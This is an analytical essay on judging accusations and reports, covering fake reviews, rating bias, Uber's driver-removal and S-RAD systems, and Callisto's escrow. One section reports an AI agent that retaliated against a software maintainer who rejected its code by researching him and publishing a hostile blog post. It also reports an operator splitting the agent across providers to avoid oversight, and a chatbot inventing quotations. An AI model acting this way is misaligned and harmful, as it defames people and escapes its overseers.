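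Mayzlin and colleagues did not identify any particular review as fake, and they could estimate only differences between kinds of hotel, so the total amount of cheating is unknown. Perhaps TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra praise. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for them to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, so the evidence of planted complaints is stronger than that of planted praise.

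For accusations, this suggests asking who would gain if a report were believed, such as a colleague who wants the same promotion or a former partner in a custody dispute. But a motive to lie is weak evidence of a lie. By the study's estimate, about 30 of the 36 negative reviews would have been posted without the neighbour's involvement, so a system that discarded every complaint about a hotel with a dishonest neighbour would mostly discard honest ones.

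### What a single early vote can do

A false report can also change what honest people say afterwards. On eBay, unhappy buyers were more willing to criticise a seller who already had negative ratings, but those sellers may also have been worse. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, avoided this problem with an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They altered the initial ratings of randomly chosen comments, so any later difference had to come from the altered ratings rather than the comments' quality.

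A false favourable vote at the start raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32%. Taylor (2013), one of the three researchers, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that it raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. The researchers also checked whether the false vote merely attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of that and concluded that at least some people had changed their opinion.

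When the first vote was negative, some users followed it and voted the comment down, while others voted it up to correct the unfairness, and in the long run the two reactions cancelled out. False accusations may not be corrected in the same way. Users of a news site can read the whole comment and see that it did not deserve the vote, but someone who reads that a plumber stole a ring can't check the facts, and people who want to be fair may well side with the supposed victim. A system can limit the influence of earlier reports by collecting each person's account before showing them anyone else's. However, some people with true accounts will then never write, because they would have come forward only after learning that somebody else had.

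### An AI agent attacks a software developer

The sellers on Facebook needed real people with Amazon accounts, a history of reviews and good English. He and colleagues note that Amazon's filters were more likely to catch reviews by bots or by low-paid foreign workers with poor English. Language models now produce fluent prose in any quantity for almost nothing, so a buyer of fake reviews has to pay only for the purchase and the account. Fake text that requires no purchase, such as a false accusation on an open website, costs little to produce.

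In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that pursues goals on the internet with little supervision, wrote and published an attack on a private individual, Scott Shambaugh. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes the case. Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews proposed changes to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, a platform where users give agents a personality and goals, proposed a change through an account called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for the code.

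The agent gathered public information about Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that portrayed him as an insecure man protecting his influence out of ego and fear of competition. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the agent then linked to the post in its reply to the rejection. Much of the post was speculation about Shambaugh's motives, and a court might well have treated a good part of it as opinion rather than defamation.

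In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. This generally happened where people had linked directly to the agent's post, rather than to his own account or the full discussion of the code. His estimate is informal, and he is not a neutral observer. Still, the full discussion contained his actual reason for the refusal, which the attack replaced with an invented motive. A system that passes on an accusation could attach the record of the underlying event, where one exists, so that readers do not have to look for it.

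Then the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. He suspects that someone asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot made them up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Giving the accused a chance to answer does little for due process if the recorded answer is made up. An AI system that gathers both sides of a dispute should get the accused's reply from the accused, not reconstruct it from what has appeared online.

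Shambaugh did not know at first whether a person had ordered the attack. He thought the agent might have acted without instructions, since OpenClaw agents can rewrite the file that describes their own personality. According to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and had left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

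HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for setting up a system that can produce one. It suggests that the second may suit such cases better, because perhaps no human decided what the agent would write. But either approach requires identifying someone to hold responsible, and Shambaugh had only an anonymous message.

He warns that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people, but he is predicting from a single episode. Henry Sands, quoted in Maddock (2026), *The growing threat AI chatbots pose to your reputation*, says he sees more and more coverage produced to damage a person in the expectation that AI systems will repeat it. Sands manages clients' reputations for a living, so he has an interest in making the threat sound large.

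Even rare fabrication can badly weaken a rule that counts accusers. In the invented trade of 10,000 people, 9 guilty people and about 1 innocent one had two independent accusations against them, so the probability of guilt was 90%. If one innocent person in a thousand has an enemy who files two accusations under different names, about 10 more innocent people have two accusations against them, and the probability falls to 45%. A language model can easily write the two accounts in different styles and with different details, so that they look independent.

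### Proof of purchase, and proof that two people met

Expedia's rule discourages fake reviews in two ways. The reviewer must pay for a night, and the site can identify the reviewer from the card payment. Identification carries over to accusations better than payment does. A platform can know who an accuser is, and hold a proven liar to account, without revealing the accuser's identity to the accused, who could use it to retaliate.

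The nearest equivalent to a receipt is a record that two people met. A ride-hailing company has trip logs, an employer has shift schedules, and a dating app has a list of matches. Checking such records would stop strangers and fake accounts from accusing someone they had never dealt with. It would not have stopped MJ Rathbun, because the public record of the rejected proposal proved that the agent had dealt with Shambaugh. It would also do little to stop the people most likely to hold a grudge. A hotelier has to book a room to plant a complaint on Expedia, whereas a former partner or a jealous colleague has already met the accused many times.

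Requiring a record of contact would also exclude many true accounts, because two people who met in a bar may leave no record. A safer system would note beside each report whether the contact is confirmed by records, contradicted by them or unrecorded, and would keep that note separate from any judgment about what happened. The two are easy to confuse, as Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label shows. It means only that somebody bought the product, but paid reviewers sought it because it made their praise look honest.

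### Detecting fakes one report at a time

Amazon detects fake reviews partly through patterns across many reviews. Its mass deletions in March 2020 were concentrated among certain reviewers, not certain products, which suggests that it looked for accounts with a suspicious history. Most people who accuse someone of a serious wrong do so only once, so they have no history to examine.

Distrusting first-time reviewers does not solve this. About 23% of the TripAdvisor reviews that Mayzlin and colleagues collected came from people who had never written another. These reviews were more extreme than average in both directions, with 24.3% giving one or two stars, compared with 16.4% of all reviews. That might indicate fakery, but a terrible stay may also prompt someone who doesn't normally write reviews to write one. The signs of planted complaints were less clear among these reviews than in the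 whole set, possibly because careful cheats avoid new accounts or because TripAdvisor had already removed some fakes. A filter that discounted first-time reviewers would do the most harm to the people a complaints system most needs to hear from.

The wording of a report is not much better as evidence. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ott and others, who paid people to write convincing reviews of hotels they had not visited. An algorithm could tell these from real reviews, partly because real guests wrote more specifically about the hotel's layout. But a hotel's own employee would also know the layout, just as a former partner would know the flat where an assault supposedly took place. Signs that a machine wrote the text are even weaker evidence, because plenty of honest people now ask a chatbot to help with a difficult letter, and a frightened accuser has more reason than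 most to want that help.

Mistakes in detection also do more harm here. If Amazon wrongly deletes an honest review, a kettle has one review fewer, but if a system wrongly discards an honest report of assault, it may leave a dangerous person in place. He and colleagues mention laboratory experiments in which marking fake reviews as fake, without removing them, increased people's trust in a review site. This policy does not harm a product, but a person would suffer if the words "accused of theft (possibly fake)" stayed beside their name. A system can avoid this by checking a serious accusation before showing it to others, though this also delays true warnings.

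### Seven hundredths of a star

A report can mislead even when its author doesn't mean to deceive. Customers of an American restaurant chain may discriminate against staff by race and gender when rating them, according to Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*. Employers can train or select managers but not customers, so researchers have looked for changes to the rating system itself.

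Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles (2025) found racially skewed ratings on a platform through which people hire workers for jobs in the home. Their *Nature* paper, *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, reports that replacing many possible ratings with two made both ratings and pay fairer. The platform switched without announcement from one to five stars to a thumbs up or thumbs down, so a sudden change in ratings was probably due to the new scale. The researchers used the platform's own records, with nearly 70,000 observations.

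The Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre that published a brief on the study, gives the figures:

| | Five stars | Thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of white workers | 4.79 stars on average | thumbs up about 95% of the time |
| Rating of racial minority workers | 4.72 stars on average | thumbs up about 95% of the time |
| Minority workers' earnings per dollar earned by white workers | 91 cents | no gap |

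A gap of 0.07 stars would arise if seven customers in a hundred gave a minority worker four stars for work that would have earned a white worker five. None of those customers would have noticed being unfair. But the platform used ratings to calculate pay, so the gap left minority workers earning nine cents less for every dollar white workers earned.

The researchers argue that five stars let a customer mark someone down slightly while still feeling that the rating is good. With two options, the customer has to decide whether the work was good or bad, and few people will call good work bad. They tested this in online experiments where participants rated workers of different races who performed equally well. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality, an attitude psychologists call modern racism, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale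 than on the two-point scale. Telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped, even when they still used five stars. The question raters ask themselves therefore probably matters more than the number of rating options.

*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary, notes that the data covered only male workers and calls for replication. It also answers the objection that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries less information than five stars. According to Murray, who wrote about the study for Rice University's business school, 85% of customers already gave five stars, so there was little detail to lose. Readers may not use the detail anyway, since research cited in *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* suggests that people treat four and five stars alike as good, and one and two stars alike as bad. The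 platform's pay formula did use it, and an AI system that ranks people by their average rating to two decimal places would make the same mistake. It would turn a prejudice too slight for any reader to notice into a difference in who gets the job.

### A coarser scale for accusations

An accusation is already on a two-point scale, because people either report something or do not, but this does not protect against bias in the decision to report. About 95% of ratings on the home-services platform were positive, so most customers were judging plainly good work that only a strongly prejudiced person would have called bad. Accusations come from the remaining, uncertain cases. A customer has to decide whether a worker who stood too close was clumsy or threatening, and a small prejudice can tip that decision either way. The study did not test such cases.

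Suppose customers in the invented trade accuse innocent members of one group 2% of the time instead of 1%, and guilty members 30% of the time, as before. If all 10,000 people belonged to that group, 198 innocent people would face an accusation instead of 99, and the probability that an accused person was guilty would fall from 23% to 13%. A system that gave every accusation the same weight would treat members of this group as guilty on weaker evidence than everyone else. Removing race from its data would not help, because the bias is already in the number of reports. Language models may add biases of their own when they weigh the reports.

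A plain good-or-bad choice would also lump a late arrival together with an assault. To keep more detail, the researchers suggest asking several well-defined questions with only two possible answers each. For accusations, a form could ask whether the worker went into a room the customer had asked him to stay out of, instead of how safe the customer felt. Prejudice can still affect the answer, and nobody seems to have tested whether such questions reduce bias in reports of misconduct. But unlike a low safety score, a specific claim gives the accused something to answer, and a door log or a message can sometimes confirm it.

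## Uber: misconduct reports, risk scores and the removal of drivers

Uber's trip logs can prove that an accuser and an accused met, and they also show the car's route and how long it stopped. But the company has to decide on a report quickly, since the driver may pick up someone else within minutes. Between 2017 and 2022, Uber received reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct on 400,181 of its 6.3 billion trips in the United States, or about one trip in 16,000. Steel (2025) took the number of reports from sealed court records for *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, a *New York Times* investigation.

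### From a complaint to a ban

Software screens complaints typed into Uber's app before any person reads them. *Examining Uber's Use of the Sexual Misconduct and Violence Taxonomy* (2019), by RALIANCE, an American group that works against sexual violence, describes the process. A keyword list and a machine-learning classifier each check whether a complaint concerns safety, and if either flags it, it goes to human agents. One team confirms that it concerns safety and decides whether it is urgent. If it is, a second team contacts the accuser, puts a hold on the accused's account and assigns the complaint to one of 21 categories, which range from staring to rape. A third team questions both sides and any witnesses, looks at GPS data and account histories, corrects the category if necessary and decides what happens to the accused. An auditor then categorises the report independently. If the two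 categories differ, the report goes to another auditor.

RALIANCE and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, tested the categories on two samples. The first contained 383 reports picked at random by a database query that an Uber employee wrote. The outside reviewers chose the same category as Uber for 70% of them, or 73% after allowing for a category they had not known about. The second contained 200 reports that Uber's staff had found especially hard, and the reviewers agreed with Uber on 80% of those. The reviewers agreed among themselves on only 82% of the random sample, so much of the disagreement probably came from the reports, many of which contained little more than a word such as "pervert" or "inappropriate".

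Two of the three reviewers had helped to design the categories, so this was not a fully independent check. Both samples contained only reports that already had a category, so they can't show how many complaints the software failed to recognise as safety matters. Reviewers can also agree that a report describes an unwanted kiss without knowing whether it happened.

Uber's response to a report depends on the category of misconduct, according to a second *New York Times* investigation, which the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* reprinted as *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*. Agents investigate reports of unwanted touching, kissing or penetration, and the driver can't work in the meantime. Most complaints fall into categories that Uber considers less serious, such as leering and flirting, and employees don't usually investigate those. Uber logs the complaint and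 sends the driver an automated warning with training material, which the driver doesn't have to acknowledge. Each incident adds one or more "notations" to the driver's record, depending on its severity and the evidence, and three notations lead to a ban.

Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation for Minnesota, states that support agents manually review all consumer reports and that nobody loses access over a safety report without human review. Both this and the *Times* account could be true if an agent can review a complaint without asking anyone what happened.

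For sexual assault, the presentation sets out a deliberately low standard of proof. Accusers do not have to prove what happened, and Uber does not require corroboration. A removed driver can ask for a review and submit evidence, which an agent then accepts or declines. Uber lists three reasons for reversing a decision:

- the driver supplies new evidence that proves innocence, such as dashcam footage, an audio recording or a police report;
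- Uber made an error;
- the accuser has a record of making complaints to get refunds.

So an accuser's statement can be enough to remove a driver, while a driver's denial is apparently not enough to undo the removal.

### How S-RAD chooses a driver

Uber also tries to prevent assaults before anyone complains. By 2017 its data scientists had a model that forecast which matches of driver and passenger might lead to an incident. Steel reports that the model used 43 predictors, including feedback about a "creepy driver", the history of safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup point. This work led to Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, which Uber had introduced across the United States by 2022.

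When someone requests a ride, S-RAD scores each possible pairing of that passenger with a nearby driver from 0 to 1. Uber sets thresholds that vary by city and time of day, and can move a high-scoring pairing down the list or block it. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, writes in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that the system may, for example, favour an experienced driver with a good record on late trips when a new customer requests a late-night ride in an area full of bars.

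Jurors heard about the scores in the case of Jaylynn Dean, who sued Uber over an assault in Arizona in 2023. Uber had scored her pairing with the driver at 0.81, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area, and had not told her, according to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score takes no account of the driver's gender or of past complaints against the driver. It does count how often a driver looks for trips at night and on weekends, because a driver who does this often may be looking for easy victims. By this account, Uber uses complaints to decide which drivers to remove but not to match drivers with riders, although the 2017 model had used them.

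Wong also said that it would be misleading to read the score as a probability. Only one trip in 16,000 leads to a report, even when every report of flirting is counted, so a score of 0.81 can't mean an 81% chance of assault, only that the pairing looks riskier than one with a lower score.

In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, Uber found that the tool had "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic service. That figure means little without the number of trips the tool flagged, since flagging 15% of trips at random would also anticipate about 15% of assaults. Dean's lawyer suggested that Uber could prevent half of reported assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest risk scores. If that is right, reported assaults are five times as common on those trips as on the average trip.

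Nearly all trips in the riskiest tenth would still be safe. Uber's published figures show 12,522 reports in its five most serious categories over six years, or about one per 500,000 trips. The riskiest tenth would then have about one per 100,000, and to block them all Uber would have to refuse some 100 million trips a year. Nilles argues that refusing all late requests from bars would leave people stranded, to walk home unsafely or drive drunk. An internal document from 2024 nevertheless complained that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk", and the lawyer's numbers, if correct, suggest that blocking only the trips with the very highest scores could prevent some assaults while stopping fewer trips.

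### Checking the 10% claim

Nilles credits S-RAD with helping to cut the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10% since its launch, as part of an overall drop of 44% from 2017 to 2022. The two figures seem to measure different things, because the 44% refers to serious sexual assault alone. Comparing years also can't isolate S-RAD's effect. Fortune (2022) reported that Uber's report rate had already fallen by 38% between its first and second safety reports, and that the company said the pandemic, which cut demand for rides by 80%, might be part of the reason.

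A fair test of S-RAD needs trips on which Uber calculated the scores but did not act on them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026) defines an "S-RAD Holdout Group" of such trips. If Uber chose them at random, it could compare their report rate with that of other trips, but the definition does not specify how Uber chose them. Even with random selection, the comparison would be biased in S-RAD's favor when a driver it steers away from one passenger is matched with another who is in the holdout group.

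The test would also need about 24 million trips in each of two equal groups to detect a 10% cut in all reports, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need about 750 million trips per group for the five published categories, and more than seven billion for the most serious assaults, which Nilles puts at one in five million trips. Seven billion exceeds all of Uber's American trips in those six years. Uber may therefore be able to show that S-RAD reduces reports overall, but it could hardly show a 10% fall in rapes.

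The court order requires Uber to disclose, for many of the lawsuits, the trip's score, whether the trip belonged to the holdout group, and which other drivers were available. This will help individual plaintiffs more than it helps anyone check whether S-RAD cuts reports by 10%. Suppose the holdout group contains 5% of all trips. If S-RAD does cut reports by 10%, about 5.5% of reported assaults should come from that group, and a few hundred lawsuits are too few to distinguish 5.5% from 5%. The total trips and total reports in each group would settle the question. In May 2026 the court was also asking what Uber had done to preserve S-RAD data, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026) records.

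### Drivers who stayed on the road

The *Times* found that Uber kept several drivers on after complaints and that passengers later accused them of serious assaults. In February 2023, three passengers complained about a Pennsylvania driver within 15 days. One reported a racial slur, another said he asked whether she lived alone, and the third said he stopped the car to ask for her phone number. Uber sent him a warning. According to a lawsuit, he groped and forcibly kissed a 16-year-old girl less than two weeks after the last complaint. Uber replied that at least one of the three complaints came from a customer it had identified as making repeated fraudulent claims.

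In 2020, a passenger in Texas reported that a driver, Victor Huynh Le, had offered to come into her house and give her a massage. He denied it, and Uber could not reach her, so it warned him, noted the incident and let him return to driving. Months later he sexually assaulted another passenger, and a jury convicted him. Uber's monitoring system flagged a different Texas driver for removal in June 2024, but he was still working a month later, when he assaulted a 12-year-old girl. Uber said the earlier complaints were about an extra person in his car, an issue on which it gives drivers more leeway.

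The case of Timothy Greene in Oklahoma shows how a filter for fake reports can fail. In 2019 a Lyft passenger accused him of rape. Lyft barred him, and he moved to Uber. In 2020 Uber investigated why he had taken a passenger to his own house, and let him keep driving after she said she had not felt threatened. In January 2021 another woman reported that she had feared he would kidnap her, and Uber judged the report fraudulent. That May he picked up an intoxicated woman who later woke in an unfamiliar garage, and a jury convicted him of sexual battery. Uber says Lyft never notified it about him, even though the two companies had announced a shared list of barred drivers in March 2021.

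All these cases come from lawsuits, court records, internal documents and interviews, and the reporters chose them because an accusation of assault followed. They show that Uber made particular mistakes, but not how many drivers with similar complaints never assaulted anyone. An internal Uber study from 2017 is more useful for that. It found that incidents were 12 times as likely when a driver had earlier reports of sexual misconduct. This is strong evidence that "less serious" complaints deserve attention. But if the average risk is one serious report in 500,000 trips, the risk with such a driver is still only about one in 42,000 trips.

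Other false negatives occur because victims never file a complaint. Uber's employees acknowledged that victims probably underreport out of fear or shame, and because many drivers know where their passengers live. Passengers rated only 46% of trips, according to a 2021 presentation, a figure that Representative Debbie Dingell (2026) cited in a letter to Uber's chief executive. She also asked whether the company follows up vague reports that contain troubling words, and why it could not track dishonest passengers as it tracks drivers.

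Uber's public figures were also disputed. The company says that about three quarters of the 400,181 reports were less serious, and that nobody had audited the full set, which includes mistakes and fake claims. The remaining 100,000 or so reports are still eight times the number Uber had published. That number covers only five of the 21 categories and excludes threats of sexual violence, for example.

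### What the juries decided

In 2025 a California jury found Uber not liable for an alleged assault, but the company lost the first two federal trials. In February 2026 an Arizona jury awarded Dean $8.5 million. Grantham-Philips and Golden (2026), in *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*, report that the jury held Uber responsible because the driver was its "apparent agent", meaning he appeared to act for the company. The jury did not find Uber negligent or its safety systems defective. In court, Uber's lawyers pointed out that the driver had passed several background checks and had five-star ratings, according to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*. A system that relied on earlier complaints might well not have flagged him.

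In April a North Carolina jury awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her inner thigh. The judge, Charles Breyer, had already ruled that Uber was a "common carrier" there, a transport provider answerable for its drivers' conduct. The plaintiff's lawyer, quoted in McAvoy's *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior* (2026), said the jury therefore only had to decide whether the attack happened. The driver denied it, and Uber first learned of it from the lawsuit three years later. Daily Journal's *Plaintiffs in 2nd Uber federal bellwether case win much lower verdict* (2026) attributes the small award to a 24-hour limit on damages and to the jury finding battery but not sexual assault. Uber said it would appeal both verdicts.

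A third federal trial, over a background check, never began because Uber settled with the plaintiff, a Texas woman, less than 48 hours after jury selection. Her lawyers announced the settlement in PR Newswire's *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (2026).

No jury has ruled on whether S-RAD works. In an earlier decision, which Stempel reported for Reuters, Breyer dismissed claims that the app was defective because it failed to prevent high-risk pairings, but he let plaintiffs argue that it should have offered to match passengers with drivers of the same gender. The verdicts mainly settle who pays when a driver commits an assault, so they give Uber a reason to prevent assaults but don't show which methods work.

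### Drivers removed on a disputed complaint

The Intercept's *Uber Patents Reveal Experiments With Predictive Algorithms to Identify Risky Drivers* includes the account of Varinder Kumar, who had driven for Uber almost every day for nearly five years when the company removed him in 2019. He lost $400 to $500 a week. Kumar says he went to Uber's office five times and learned only that one customer had complained and that it was "a safety issue". Nobody outside Uber can tell whether the complaint was true, and Kumar could not answer it because he did not know what he was accused of.

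Some complaints are false. At Dean's trial, a lawyer mentioned a passenger who had made several nearly identical sexual harassment complaints against Uber drivers to get her fares refunded. Each driver would have had a single, plausible complaint on his record, and the pattern became visible only when someone compared all her complaints. Uber has identified such customers and disregards their allegations when it decides whom to remove. But nobody has published how common these customers are, and Uber benefits from calling a complaint fraudulent, since this makes its trips look safer and saves it a refund. Passengers may also be quicker to complain about drivers of some races, just as they may rate them lower.

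The clearest figure on appeals comes from Uber. In 2023 a Minnesota charity, Somali Community Resettlement Services, began helping drivers to appeal. It submitted 51 cases, and Uber reactivated around 12% of the drivers, or about six people. The figure covers only drivers who went to one charity, and it does not separate misconduct from other reasons for removal, such as forged documents. Uber's staff decided the appeals, and a driver who had done nothing wrong but had no camera would probably have lost, so the share of wrongful removals could be well above 12%. It could also be lower, if drivers with good cases were the most likely to seek help.

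Surveys of removed drivers have a similar weakness, because drivers with a grievance are the most likely to answer, and a questionnaire can't establish what happened in the car. The best evidence would come from having someone independent of Uber re-examine a random sample of removals.

Some places already require parts of a fairer procedure. A 2022 Washington State law requires ride-hailing companies to give a removed driver a written statement of the reason and the policy violated. The companies must also agree on an appeals process with a Driver Resource Center, which can represent the driver. In New York City, a 2016 agreement lets drivers appeal with the help of a drivers' guild, at hearings run by the American Arbitration Association. Uber's presentation describes both processes but gives no reversal rates.

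### Looking for 100 offenders among a million drivers

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 drivers, of whom 100 are sexual offenders. It builds a detector that flags 80% of the offenders and 1% of the other drivers. These figures are invented, and the detector is better than any Uber has described.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other drivers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
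| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged drivers (0.8%) are offenders. The detector flags 125 innocent drivers for each offender because 1% of the many innocent drivers is far more than 80% of the few offenders. At least half of the flagged drivers would be offenders only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 12,500 innocent drivers.

A second detector, like a second accusation, adds much evidence only if it is independent of the first. If the first detector flags a driver because he works late on Saturdays near bars, a second one using the same trip data will probably flag him too.

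Yet a flagged driver is almost 400 times as likely to be an offender as an unflagged one. Whether that justifies a measure against flagged drivers depends on how much the measure would hurt the 125 innocent people and how much harm by the one offender it would prevent.

If a ban cost each of the 9,999 innocent drivers what Kumar lost, together they would lose between $4 million and $5 million a week, though nobody had accused them of anything. Some people might accept that loss to stop 80 sexual offenders, but a ban should be compared with less drastic measures, not with doing nothing. Sending a drunk passenger a different driver at 2 a.m. removes some of the danger, while the flagged driver loses one trip and the passenger waits perhaps a few more minutes.

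Changing a driver's pairings can penalize the driver if it happens every night. Drivers with day jobs may be able to work only evenings and weekends, and S-RAD treats those hours as a sign of risk. Jeremy Gillula, a former technology director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made this objection to an Uber patent that rated night drivers as less safe, and pointed out that working hours may correlate with race. Uber said at the time that it had no products tied to the patent. Drivers who keep losing late trips may never find out why, a problem that the EU's Platform Work Directive addresses.

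### Stronger measures need stronger evidence

Uber adjusts some measures to the strength of the evidence. Its service for teenagers accepts only drivers with no reports of sexual misconduct. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a driver with one false complaint loses only one kind of trip. Dingell asked why the same rule does not apply to every ride. If it did, a single complaint made to get a refund could end a driver's work with Uber.

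The same reasoning suggests a scale for other cases:

| Evidence | Measure it could support | What an innocent driver loses |
|---|---|---|
| A high risk score and no complaint | A different pairing | Some trips |
| One vague or minor complaint | A call to the passenger, a request for the driver's side, no trips with teenagers | One kind of trip |
| A specific report of assault on a recorded trip | Suspension during a prompt investigation | Days or weeks of income |
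| A specific report that other evidence supports, or several independent reports | Removal, with reasons and an appeal | A livelihood |

The second row differs most from Uber's practice. An automated warning does little to protect passengers, and it leaves a note on the driver's record that nobody has examined. Three such notes can look like strong evidence. A phone call after the first complaint, while the passenger still remembers the trip, would make a later count of complaints more informative.

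The hardest case is a detailed report of rape with nothing else to support it. Uber has good reason to use a low standard of proof, since assaults rarely have witnesses and waiting for proof would send many offenders back to work. A ban is also much less severe than prison, so it requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Uber can often check a report against its own data. In Houston in 2023, a passenger reported that her driver had raped her after she woke up with him in a motel. Uber's records showed that a trip of about 22 minutes had stayed open for five hours, that the car had stopped near a motel, and that she had not responded to three automated attempts to contact her. If the records neither support nor contradict a report, removal may still be right, but Uber should tell the driver what the accuser alleges and allow an appeal in which his own account counts as evidence.

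Cameras in cars would reduce the number of such cases. Uber found in 2017 that cameras that recorded by default would be affordable, discourage misconduct and help drivers. Internal messages show that it decided against requiring them largely because controlling drivers so closely might turn them from contractors into employees. Uber also cites privacy and practical difficulties. Drivers may record their trips, but those who don't will rarely have the footage requested under the appeal rules.

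## Callisto: sealed reports that open when a second accuser appears

Uber can check a report of assault against a trip log, but a student assaulted in a friend's room usually has no such record. The best evidence may be another person whom the same man assaulted. Callisto, an American nonprofit, tries to find that person before either victim has to accuse anyone openly.

### The first accuser's problem

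Harassment cases often begin with one reluctant accusation, which others quickly follow. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) explain the reluctance in *Information Escrows*. The accused usually attacks the first accuser's credibility, and her word alone rarely prevails against his. Other victims could support her, but before she speaks she can't know whether they exist or would dare to come forward. Each victim of the same man may therefore wait for another to go first, and he may never face a complaint.

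Once the first accusation is public, the opposite problem appears. Later accusers may be copying it, or may have reinterpreted an ambiguous moment of their own after reading it.

Ayres and Unkovic proposed an allegation escrow, in which a trusted intermediary keeps an accuser's report sealed and forwards it only after receiving a chosen number of other reports about the same person. The first accuser no longer has to face the accused alone, and later accusers can't copy a report they haven't seen. If two students describe the same odd behaviour by a professor, the resemblance is itself evidence, provided they have not talked to each other outside the escrow.

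An escrow can't help the only victim of someone who offends once, and it can also do harm. Someone who would otherwise have complained openly may use the escrow instead, and if no second accuser comes forward, the report stays sealed and nobody investigates. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want accusers to keep the right to complain alone at any time. They expect escrows to help most where many true reports go unmade and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing, and they considered sexual harassment at universities a particularly strong candidate.

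### From a phone number to a lawyer's call

Callisto began on campuses in 2015. In the first version, Callisto Campus, a student could write a time-stamped record, send it to the college, or have the system alert the college only if another student named the same person. Colleges had to adopt the system and pay for it, and Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, says in Harris (2023), *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)*, that many did not want to. The current version, Callisto Vault, does not require colleges to adopt it. Since October 2023, anyone with a .edu email address has been able to use it for free.

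Entering someone for matching takes about five minutes. The accuser gives the state where the incident happened, contact details, and something that identifies the accused, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. Callisto does not match on names, because too many people share them. That rule would have prevented the error a screening program made when it confused Chris Robinson with someone in Texas who had the same name.

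Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Callisto* how the system keeps the entry unreadable. Rajan was Callisto's chief technology officer, so this is the designers' own account.

1. The accuser's browser disguises the identifier and sends it to a key server, which uses a secret key to turn it into a long, random-looking string. The server never learns the identifier, but the same identifier always produces the same string.
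2. From the string, the browser calculates a tag and two further numbers, which define a straight line. One is the line's slope. The other, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, is the secret that will unlock the entry.
3. The browser picks one point on the line, at a position that depends on the accuser's account, so different accusers get different points.
4. The browser encrypts the entry with a new key and locks that key with the secret. It then encrypts the locked key and the point so that only a lawyer working with Callisto can open them.
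5. Callisto's database stores the result beside the tag. It can detect that two tags are equal without revealing whom they stand for.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 3. An accuser at position 2 gets a point at height 13, because 7 + 2 × 3 = 13. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so a lawyer who opens only this entry learns nothing about the secret. A second accuser at position 5 gets a point at height 22. The two points give the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and therefore the secret, 13 − 2 × 3 = 7. Someone who names the same person twice from one account gets the same point both times, so the second entry doesn't help reveal the secret. Callisto uses numbers of about 77 digits, so nobody could find the secret by guessing.

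The weakest part is the key server's own key. Phone numbers are easy to list, so a thief who had that key and the database could try every number to find out who had been accused. Callisto splits the key between two servers with different administrators and limits how quickly anyone can send requests. Its staff have no key to the identifying details, so a court could not force them to hand over the details. The lawyers can read them after a match, but attorney-client privilege is meant to keep what they learn out of court.

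When two tags match, the database alerts a Callisto lawyer, who can see only the details needed to assign the case, such as the state and the type of misconduct. This lawyer assigns each accuser a separate legal adviser. The adviser opens the accuser's entry, checks it, and contacts the accuser to discuss options, including a police report, a lawsuit, a complaint under Title IX (the federal law against sex discrimination in education) and doing nothing. If both accusers agree, the advisers introduce them to each other. The system does not notify the accused, the college or the police.

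### What a match establishes

A match means only that two user accounts have entered the same identifier. Accusers can describe what happened in a separate tool, the Incident Log, but only the person who wrote an entry can open it, and Callisto lets people use either tool without the other. The advisers therefore have to talk to the accusers to learn whether their descriptions are similar.

The system can also miss a real match if two accusers know the same man by different accounts or he changes his username. Accusers can give several identifiers to reduce this risk, and after a match the lawyers can add others they find.

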